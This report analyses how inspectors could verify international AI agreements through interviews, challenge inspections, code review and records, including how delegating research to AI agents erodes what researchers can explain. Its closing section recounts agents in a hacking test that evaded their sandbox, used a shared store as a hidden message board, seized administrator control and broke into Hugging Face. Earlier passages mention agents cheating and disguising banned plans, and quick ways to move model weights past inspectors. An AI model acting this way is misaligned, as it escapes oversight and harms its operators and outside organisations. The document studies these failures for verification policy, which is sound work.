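Surprise helps when inspectors can arrive faster than a violator can remove the evidence. Iraq's calutron magnets were so large that inspectors could photograph them on the trucks taking them away. But a well-organised violator could load a truck within the 12 hours' notice the Convention gives, and the 75 Syrian cylinders disappeared when there was no need to hurry.

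Inspectors can avoid the problem by already being at the site. Under a 1987 missile treaty, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. The arrangement lasted thirteen years. Many countries have also signed an additional protocol with the IAEA that lets inspectors request access to another part of a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or usually two hours if they are already there. Staff may be able to lock a door or hide some papers in two hours, but they don't have time to dismantle a production line.

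Speed matters less when inspectors are looking for residues. The North Korean samples revealed separations from several years earlier, and the Syrian barrels still contained chemical agent after the government that made it had fallen. A slow inspection can still establish that work took place, although residues are often a poor guide to how much someone produced or who ordered it.

Staff can agree on a simple lie in a few minutes, but they need longer to prepare for detailed questions about their work. The Convention may give them five days, and a minder can pass one witness's answers on to the next. Inspectors could limit this coordination by questioning several people at once, in separate rooms, about ordinary matters such as who had used a room and when it was last full. Small differences would be normal, but if one person remembered a busy laboratory and another an empty store, inspectors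 would know to ask about the discrepancy.

The number of people who have to keep the secret may matter as much as how much notice the hosts get. At Vector the hosts had weeks to prepare, and technical staff still contradicted the official story. Three people running a secret project could agree on their answers by phone before the inspectors arrived. They could also erase a computer's files in that time, which is a serious difficulty for any challenge-inspection clause in an AI agreement.

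## Draft AI agreements that provide for interviews and challenge inspections

AI agreements that provide for interviews and challenge inspections exist only as proposals so far. Their drafters took both ideas from arms control but had to adapt them, because staff can copy or delete evidence in minutes and research projects may soon need very few staff.

### Hundreds of potential witnesses

In their July 2025 report, Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" for checking compliance with an AI agreement. Three depend on hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering. The hardware needs much more research before governments could rely on it, while interviews could begin at short notice. Baker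 and colleagues think a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, but they are unsure how effective interviews would be.

Interviews depend on how hard it is to keep many people quiet, and large groups built the best-known AI models. Baker and colleagues counted the names that developers published. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 (85 of them core contributors), Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 (222 core), and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini (712 core). The companies defined contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out many useful witnesses, such as the people who built and maintained the data centres.

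If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of giving away a secret, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 per cent. With five people, it would be about 5 per cent. The real chances are not independent, because a government can vet, train and frighten a whole team at once, and many of the 287 might not know the secret. Still, inspectors lose most of their advantage when a project shrinks from hundreds of people to a handful.

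The number of witnesses also depends on the violation. If a laboratory secretly misuses a data centre that inspectors know about, the researchers and the staff who manage the computers may notice. An undeclared data centre involves far more people, including builders, guards, maintenance workers, suppliers of chips and electricity, and the finance and legal staff who handled the contracts.

Automation would weaken interviews by leaving fewer witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect leaders and data-centre staff to remain, and also mention the people who oversee AI systems in use. Leaders know what a project is for, but they have the most to lose by admitting a violation. Data-centre staff may have less reason to lie, but they may know only that the chips were in use. A secret research system might have no overseers outside the small group that runs it. Baker and colleagues also suggest that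 developers could train AI engineers to report violations.

### Whom to interview, and what to ask

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Article VIII* lists the research the treaty would restrict, including better methods of creating the most advanced models, ways of training models on scattered or ordinary computers, and more efficient AI chips. The treaty's agency would classify each activity as banned or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring.

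*Article IX* suggests three ways to check for restricted research. The agency could interview people who used to do this research or now work in a neighbouring field, and it could track their jobs and whereabouts. It could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects whose work is hard to tell apart from restricted research.

MIRI's staff later published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. An interviewer holding two interviews a day for 200 days a year could see 400 people, so thirteen could see all 5,000 once a year. Seeing all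 70,000 would take 175 interviewers, which is still feasible for an international agency. Automation had not visibly reduced the number of potential witnesses by 2025, when OpenAI named 470 contributors to GPT-5.

The later version gives the United States and China much more control over the checking:

| | Original draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who interviews researchers | The treaty's agency | The United States and China |
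| What they monitor about researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |
| Who provides the embedded auditors | The treaty's agency | The United States and China |
| Who approves a challenge inspection | A majority of the Executive Council | The Executive Council by consensus |

The later draft also allows the researcher's home country to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This is a reasonable precaution when the interviewer works for a rival power and may be tempted to ask for trade secrets. But a Chinese researcher answering American questions in front of a Chinese official would have some of the same reasons for caution as the scientists in Baghdad had in front of their minders.

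Baker and colleagues propose an arrangement that would protect witnesses better. Employees would regularly visit a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. Everyone would stay the same length of time, so an informer would not stand out. Employees could also use a computer there to check what their employer had declared about their own work. Representatives of both sides would supervise, but neither could see the screen. Inspectors would not learn the company's secrets, and the company would find it harder to intimidate employees.

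The two sides would agree on a narrow set of questions in advance to protect other secrets. The serious drawback is that the company could rehearse the answers. UNSCOM's inspectors exposed the false story at Al Hakam by asking about chicken feed in far more detail than its staff had prepared for. A compromise would be to agree on the subjects but let inspectors choose the wording and ask follow-up questions.

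Governments could also start interviewing before any treaty exists. In 2024 Wasil, Berglund and colleagues proposed regular interviews with staff at leading AI companies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a US government agency hold them. Officials would ask about the company's most impressive and most worrying AI capabilities, how much AI speeds up its research, and its safety plans and culture. Nuclear and aviation regulators already hold similar interviews, but they mainly look for safety problems and can usually assume that no government has ordered the staff to lie.

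The question about speed suits delegated research because people can answer it without understanding the methods. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which one AI system makes a company's research two to three times faster and its successor makes it ten times faster, though the scientists do not always understand why the new system's ideas work. An engineer there might be unable to explain the ideas but could still report that a month's work now takes three days. Regular interviews would also let officials compare later answers with earlier ones, given when the staff may have had less to hide.

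### Challenge inspections in the draft treaty

Under *Article X* of MIRI's draft treaty, any member country can request a challenge inspection of a site, and a majority of the Executive Council can approve it if there is credible information about dangerous AI activity. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The agency can carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, unless the council changes the limit.

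MIRI modelled its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but made them much faster and closed the gap that lets people carry evidence out of a site. However, MIRI's inspections need a vote in favour, whereas inspections under the convention go ahead unless its council votes to stop them. Approval is even harder in the later draft because the council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

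Scher and colleagues designed the council this way because they think no AI agreement would work without both countries. Each country would also run its own checks, using its intelligence services and everything the agreement's technical body collected. These checks would help a government decide whether to be suspicious, but they would not give anyone access to a site.

Article X protects witnesses better than resolution 1441 did in Iraq. Members must not punish whistleblowers and must offer them and their families asylum. Companies cannot use non-disclosure agreements to stop staff from reporting violations. The article protects people who give credible information about a violation or another serious danger, but it does not clearly cover a researcher who has a private interview and reports nothing. That researcher's government may still wonder what the inspectors heard, as Iraqi scientists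 feared their government would.

Twenty visits a year might be enough to check a country's most suspicious large data centres, but would be far too few to search for small research projects, which could be in almost any office.

### When a project needs only compute

In June 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI published *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check a ban on research. Eight are meant for covert projects, twelve for declared organisations, and five for checking how declared chips are used. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher ranks interviews fourth among the eight for covert projects, behind whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering. The ranking is informal, but it reflects a view that interviews would be easy to introduce but less effective than other methods.

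One reason for that view is that a banned project could be small. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than a single server of eight H100s, a common AI chip. The later MIRI draft requires monitoring only for clusters more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A challenge inspection of a banned project could therefore find no illegal equipment.

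A covert project has also needed experts, and few people have the skills to advance the most capable models. Most AI research currently requires both human experts and computing power (compute), but Scher expects that once AI systems can do the research, "only compute is needed".

Someone would still have to obtain the chips, pay for the electricity and decide what the AI agents should work on, but these people would not need to be AI researchers. A government could give the job to three trusted officials instead of recruiting from the few thousand researchers whom inspectors were already interviewing. Those researchers could then all truthfully deny involvement, and the interviews would miss the project.

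The officials might still need a large data centre eventually. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in bigger ones, so researchers have to test them at scale, and training a powerful model takes far more compute than most experiments. If inspectors monitored all the large clusters, they might notice when someone tried to use the results of secret research.

### A model that leaves in 13 minutes

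Suppose inspectors suspect AI agents of running banned experiments at a data centre, and the host country takes the full 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The agents use a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 billion bits per second can send the whole model elsewhere in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, and could do so 108 times in 24 hours.

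Article X would allow officials to search a departing engineer for a hard drive, but it does not mention data sent out over a cable. Staff could send out the transcripts even faster than the model, since a million pages of plain text take up roughly 3 gigabytes, which the same link could carry in under three seconds. They would then have most of the day to erase the originals.

They would also need somewhere to run the model. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen would be just enough to hold the weights. That is below the limit of sixteen in the later MIRI draft. The agents could therefore continue their work on an unmonitored cluster that was legal to own, although far fewer could run at once.

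If the original data centre were large, most of it would have to stay behind, because nobody could dismantle thousands of chips, with their cabling, cooling and power supply, in a day without attracting attention. But two people could load a single eight-chip server into a van, and officials at the gate might stop it only if they arrived before it left.

With the hardware still in place, inspectors could get useful answers from people who knew little about the experiments. They could ask technicians when the machines arrived and how heavily they had been used, then compare the answers with the electricity bills. Purchasing staff could tell them who ordered the chips and the reason given. Network engineers would know who could copy a model off the system and whether anyone had sent out a large file since the inspection notice arrived. The internet provider might have traffic figures that the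 data centre could not alter, much as foreign suppliers had sales records that Iraq could not reach. But a one-terabyte transfer would not stand out in a busy data centre's traffic.

Inspectors could use these answers to establish that a large computing project had taken place, who had ordered it and who had taken part. They would find it much harder to learn how the experiments worked. The person in charge could truthfully say that the agents had designed them, and without code or transcripts, inspectors might be unable to tell banned research from permitted work on the same chips. No witness could prove that every copy of the model was gone, because a colleague might have secretly kept one.

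Embedded auditors would already be on site when a suspicion arose, as American inspectors were at Votkinsk. The United States also stations two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear power plants. An auditor would know whether a computer room had been busy the week before, and could ask about a folder the day it was deleted. But a government would be very unlikely to invite auditors to a secret site.

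### Code review and compulsory records

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors at AI companies combine interviews with audits of documents and training records, and possibly with code reviews. They acknowledge that a company could hide its code or move the work to an organisation that had not registered as an AI developer. Data centre staff could also falsify the logs.

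Code review could recover some of the information that interviews miss when scientists delegate research to AI systems. If an agent writes a new training method that nobody at the laboratory understands, the code still specifies every step. Scher suggests using an AI system to screen an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only signs of banned research, so human inspectors would not see other secrets. It would be hard to ensure that the organisation submits everything and that nobody can trick the system into missing a violation. Inspectors would also need confidence that the system was not sabotaging the review.

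Scher also wants inspectors to review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for previously unknown methods. An unfamiliar method would give interviewers something specific to ask about, as the missing growth medium did in Iraq. They could ask who introduced it, when, and on which computers it was tested. If the scientists answered that their AI agents had found it, which might well be true, the inspectors could ask to see the agents' transcripts.

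Inspectors can read the AI agents' transcripts only if the laboratory has kept them. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations keep records of their meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and hand over any that inspectors request. If the rule also covered transcripts, deleting them would itself be a violation, even if inspectors never found out what the agents had done. Scher considers such records easier to introduce than embedded auditors but weaker as evidence.

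Cost is a weak objection to keeping transcripts. Baker and colleagues calculated, using prices from around 2024, that storing a byte of text for a month costs roughly 0.02 per cent as much as processing it with a large model, so storing it for five years would cost about 1 per cent as much. Privacy is a stronger objection, because transcripts can include medical data or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might keep some sensitive data for only a few days, but inspectors trying to reconstruct a research programme would need it for far longer. An agreement could require companies to keep research transcripts longer than customers' conversations.

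A company could also rewrite its records before handing them over. Scher mentions a signed ledger of software code as one way to make this harder. The company could regularly give inspectors a hash of each file, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later changed the file, its hash would no longer match. The same method could work for transcripts, which inspectors would read only if a question arose. But inspectors could not use hashes to detect a run that the company never recorded.

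To find missing runs, inspectors could compare the records with the total computing done at the site. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors might estimate that total from the chips' power use. If the chips had been busy for 10,000 hours and the records accounted for only 7,000, interviewers could ask the technicians and project leaders about the other 3,000. This method resembles the mass balance that UNSCOM used for anthrax, and it has a similar weakness. The computing a chip does per unit of electricity varies with the task, so a small secret project could fall within the margin of error.

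These checks apply only to organisations and chips that inspectors already know about. The three officials with a dozen chips in a rented office would submit no code and keep no compulsory records. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have the best chance of finding them.

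## What researchers know about work they delegated to AI agents

Most AI research takes place at companies, where inspectors could easily find and question the staff. How much the staff could explain depends on what work they delegate to AI agents and how closely they follow it afterwards. AI companies have published a good deal about how much they delegate, but there is less evidence about what their researchers still understand. Most of the relevant experiments tested students or software developers.

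### How much researchers delegate

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises a report OpenAI published that November, adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the rise may come from a better choice of tasks.

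Agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent eight hours reading what the agents had done would have ten or eleven minutes for each hour of their work. Agents may spend some of that time waiting for programs to finish, but the researcher also has other things to do. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

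*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that in engineering people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, so they don't show how common this feeling is.

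Anthropic has also estimated the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to about 26 per cent in August, though none of the work was fully autonomous. For the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude study and rate them, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A model's ratings of its own contribution need an outside check, but the trend agrees with OpenAI's figures.

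Delegation may also leave researchers knowing less about one another's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main internal help channel also fell. An Anthropic employee similarly said that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness". Inspectors depend on that awareness for corroboration, because a colleague who helped fix an experiment could tell them what it was for.

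### A study in which agents devised the methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which the division between human and AI work is unusually clear. The researchers wanted to reduce unwanted behaviour, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false beliefs, in small AI models. They chose ten kinds of behaviour, the models to work on and the benchmarks (standard tests) that would measure success. They allowed each method about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and ruled out methods that learned from the test data, copied a stronger model, or made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

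The agents did the rest. For each behaviour, four of them surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, writing the code, training the model and sending it to a separate program for scoring. They could read one another's results. Each round began with a fresh copy of the agent, whose only record of earlier rounds was a file of notes. Across all runs the agents produced 1,601 methods.

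The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could pick the best of about 150 attempts while the people could not test and revise their ideas. In a separate comparison, agents that began from a person's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

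The people who ran this experiment could have told an inspector what it was for, who approved it and how they measured success. They would have had more difficulty explaining the methods. Chen and colleagues say the agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them, so the researchers made each agent write a short paper before training, giving the reasons for its method, the data and the exact procedure. The system then locked the paper so that the agent could not revise it after seeing the score.

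Anyone with the right training could use such a paper to explain a winning method. Many of the methods were also variations on familiar techniques: 95 per cent of those aimed at power-seeking trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers. But the paper gives only the agent's reasons for expecting the method to work, so readers cannot learn from it why that method eventually beat the others. The study's main text reports no test of whether the human researchers could explain why it did.

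The written explanations also needed checking. A second AI model compared each paper with the code and rejected papers that left out an important step. The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in eight of these the agent had tried to disguise a banned plan to get it through review. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported as a success. But a researcher who repeated an agent's description to an inspector without looking at the code could still say something false without meaning to.

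### What people remember of work done with AI help

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 52 software developers who had to learn a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Only some could use an AI assistant. They did not finish significantly faster than the others, and they scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz that everyone then took without AI.

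The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind, but the two groups' scores would still overlap a good deal. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen person who had used AI would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about three times in ten.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that participants who delegated the work to the AI had the lowest scores. Those who stayed engaged with the material kept more of what they had learned. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who delegated may have been less interested in the library to begin with.

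Other trials suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that, among 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked it to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, with the harm concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

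An inspection interview would ask about work the witness had already finished, which resembles an experiment in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026). Its authors asked 55 students to recall a line of code from the program they had just submitted:

| | Worked without AI (26) | Worked with AI (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a line accurately, same day | 85% | 48% |
| Recalled a line accurately, 48 hours later | 65% | 45% |
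| Could not recall any line, 48 hours later | 4% | 41% |

All of these students had submitted the programs honestly, but two days later about four in ten of the assisted group could not produce a single line, and an inspector might not arrive until six months after the work was done.

It is unclear how far these results apply to expert AI researchers. Experts already know their field, and an unfamiliar method may remind them of several they have used. They usually work on a project for weeks, and their careers depend on the outcome, whereas the students had one session. But experts also delegate much larger tasks, and someone who delegates a week of experiments has less contact with the details than a student who asks ChatGPT for a function and pastes it in.

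Expertise also creates a problem for the interviewer. A good researcher who has forgotten what an agent did, or never knew, can often work out what it probably did. An answer based on that inference may sound fluent but be wrong about the particular case.

### Why delegators may still understand a good deal

People can't choose sensible goals or judge results without understanding the subject. OpenAI's September report says that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Planning at that level made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. To intervene usefully, a researcher has to notice that something has gone wrong.

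Scientists outside the AI companies also stay involved. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests for it to carry out research work, and more often when the request needed expertise. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, and the messages don't include checks that scientists made elsewhere. In separate case studies on scientific computing, OpenAI found that agents could not reliably tell whether their own work was scientifically valid. They often sounded confident about clear errors, so people had to find ways to check the results.

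People may keep some kinds of knowledge even where AI replaces others. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers. Nearly all had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, but they still asked them about business rules, project conventions and the overall design.

How much a delegator needs to understand depends largely on how they judge the result. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a program calculated a score, so a person could pick the winner from the top of a list. Without such a score, the researcher has to examine the reasoning, and mistakes are hardest to catch in these cases. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research on making AI systems safe includes many tasks of this kind, and that people and agents may miss the same errors, so a researcher could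 understand a project well and explain it confidently but still be mistaken.

People may also have less to contribute as the agents improve. OpenAI's staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Many expected AI to take over parts of a project first, while people kept control of its direction, and eventually to run whole research cycles. One professor predicted that companies would then try to remove people from the process for slowing it down.

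For now, inspectors can usefully ask researchers about the times they intervened in the agents' work. A researcher may remember very little of a run that went smoothly, but should remember the day the agents spent a large budget on the wrong experiment. Iraq's engineers could describe broken centrifuges because they had repaired them, and an AI researcher may similarly be able to describe the few failures that the agents could not repair themselves.

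### Proofs without an explanation

Mathematicians face a similar problem with AI-generated proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with summaries of its reasoning and formal versions of many proofs. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, so a mathematician can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others that day.

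A checked proof can satisfy someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but it may disappoint a mathematician who wants an idea to use elsewhere. Inspectors would usually be more like the first person. To decide whether a laboratory had used a banned training method, they would need to know what the method did and what it produced. They could often manage without a theory of why it worked, which the laboratory may not have either.

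But a proof contains every step needed to check it, whereas the final code of a training method leaves out much of how the method was developed. Inspectors could run the code to confirm that the method works, but they would need transcripts or a witness to learn how many other methods the agents had tried, whether any of those were banned, and who had decided to continue.

### When failing to explain stops being suspicious

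UNSCOM's inspectors became suspicious when staff at Al Hakam could not explain their supposed jobs. Delegating work to AI agents makes such a failure weaker evidence of deception, because it leaves more honest people unable to explain their work.

Suppose that inspectors interview 1,000 AI researchers, 100 of whom are deceiving them about their work, and ask each one to explain a recent project. If the researchers do most of their own work, perhaps 60 per cent of the deceivers fail and only 5 per cent of the honest researchers do. That makes 60 deceivers and 45 honest researchers who fail, so a researcher who fails has a 57 per cent chance (60 out of 105) of being a deceiver, up from 10 per cent before the question.

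Now suppose that everyone delegates, and that 70 per cent of the deceivers and 60 per cent of the honest researchers cannot explain their work. The inspectors then have 610 people to follow up, 70 deceivers and 540 honest researchers. The chance that any one of them is a deceiver is 11.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before the question was asked, so the inspectors have learned almost nothing from it.

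The calculation could even turn around. A deceiver who expects the question can ask an AI model to write a detailed explanation and then learn it, while an honest researcher may see no need to prepare. If only 40 per cent of the deceivers failed, compared with 60 per cent of the honest staff, a failure would be slightly reassuring:

| Invented case | Deceivers who fail | Honest staff who fail | Chance of deception after a failure | Chance of deception after a good answer |
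|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers do their own work | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Researchers delegate | 70% | 60% | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| Researchers delegate and deceivers rehearse | 40% | 60% | 6.9% | 14.3% |

Nobody has measured these rates for AI researchers. When students tried to recall their own code, the honest failure rate rose from 4 to 41 per cent on that one question, which suggests that it could also rise a lot among researchers. But recalling a line of code is a much narrower task than explaining a project, and nobody in the experiment had a reason to deceive.

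Inspectors could estimate how often honest researchers fail to answer their questions by first asking the same questions at laboratories where nobody suspects a violation. If most researchers there can't say why an agent chose one method over another, inspectors should not hold it against a suspect who can't either.

### One researcher, five questions

A hypothetical researcher, Ana, works at an AI company whose government has signed an agreement restricting new training methods. In March she asked a group of agents to reduce the computing power needed to train a language model. They tried 150 methods in a week, and the company adopted the best one. In September an inspector asks her the five questions that inspectors had for weapons scientists.

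Ana can easily confirm that the work happened. She knows when she started the agents, which computers they used and roughly how long they ran, and the inspector can compare her answers with the computing records. But she can't be sure that the agents did nothing else. They may have tried a banned method overnight, dropped it and left it out of their summary. Staff can miss things much more serious than a failed experiment: in July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. If Ana denies that any banned research took place, the inspector learns only that she did not ask for it or notice it.

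Ana's answers about who ordered the work should be the most complete. She wrote the instructions, her manager approved them, and both knew what the company hoped to gain. If she can't say why she started a week of expensive experiments, delegation is a poor excuse. But an instruction can be very broad. A manager who wants a banned method could ask for the cheapest possible training run and let the agents find the method. So the inspector should also ask what Ana told the agents not to do. Chen and colleagues had to write their prohibitions down, and a laboratory working under an agreement would have good reason to do the same.

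Ana can also name most of the people and equipment involved. She should know which AI model the agents used, who could open the project's files and who paid. The spending would be hard to overlook, because at OpenAI the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October, at the prices the company charges customers. Ana may not know how many agents took part, because an agent can start others to help it. Her colleagues may be less useful witnesses than they would have been a few years ago, especially if she asked an AI model about her technical problems instead of them.

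A scientist who had AI agents test 150 methods will probably struggle to explain how the work was done. She can say that the winning method changed the order of the training data, because she read it in the agents' report. She may only be able to guess why this helped, and she may remember two or three of the 149 methods that lost. If two colleagues give the same account, all three may have read the same report, in which case the inspector has only one source.

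Ana would do better with questions about her own decisions, such as what result she required before she accepted the method, whether anything surprised her, and what she asked the agents to run again. The inspector could also let her open the records and find the experiment that persuaded her. Someone who supervised the project should know where to look, even if she can't recite what is there. This would test whether she supervised the work, though a deceiver with several weeks to prepare could learn the files too.

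The inspector might also ask how much faster the agents made her, a question that Wasil and colleagues proposed for regular government interviews. Her estimate may be far off. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they were producing about four times as much as they would without AI, but Anthropic suspected that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, also had difficulty. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Dated records of how long particular tasks took would be a better guide than Ana's impression.

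Finally, Ana can point to what she believes remains, which is the code, the saved models and the folders where she expects the transcripts to be. She can't rule out that an agent made other copies, just as an Iraqi scientist couldn't rule out that a colleague had hidden papers in his garden.

Ana's own skills may matter less than a centrifuge engineer's did. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people did better with AI than they later did without it. Similarly, Ana's successful project is weak evidence that she could repeat it alone. But with the same agents, a colleague who had never heard of the method might need only her original instructions and another week. To judge how quickly the company could restart the research, the inspector should find out which models it can still run and how much computing power it has.

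## The 2026 investigations of AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had broken into other organisations' computers without being asked to. By then the attacks had ended, and investigators had to work out what the agents had done from transcripts, security alerts and whatever the staff could tell them. Inspectors looking into research delegated to AI agents would have much the same task.

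### What people at OpenAI noticed

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers. The agents could still fetch software from a shared internal store called Artifactory.

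According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents assigned these tasks kept looking for other ways to pass. They found that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory and began using it as a message board. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there.

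| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes in Artifactory and reached the internet through it | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
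| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the route the agents had used |
| 7–8 July | Started a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's research systems | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents to the attack |

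Hugging Face is an online platform where people share AI models and data. The agents got in by using login credentials they found exposed on the internet, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran commands on 41 of its data-processing servers and downloaded four private collections of code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

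### The alert of 27 June

The responders who looked into the June alert knew about the message board. But when OpenAI cleaned up Artifactory a week later, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. An inspector who interviewed only those leaders in early July could have received a sincere denial. Similarly, the Iraqi officials who dealt with UN inspectors may not have known about the anthrax near the palace.

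OpenAI gives no reason in its timeline for the advice to let the run continue. The on-call staff may have thought that attacks on nearby systems were normal in a hacking test, or that the sandbox would hold. Or they may have recognised a danger and accepted it to avoid losing the results. Under an agreement on AI research, inspectors would need to know whether the staff made a mistake or took a deliberate risk.

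Only the people on duty that day can say what they were thinking. An inspector could ask them what they saw, what they believed the agents could reach, whom they told and what would have made them stop the run. They could answer these questions without understanding how the agents had taken over Artifactory. The inspector could then check their answers against the messages they sent at the time, since knowing that the advice turned out badly may affect how they remember that day.

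OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Under its new rules for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule would also help an inspector, because anyone who let a run continue should be able to say what convinced them it was safe.

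### Six days of outside investigation

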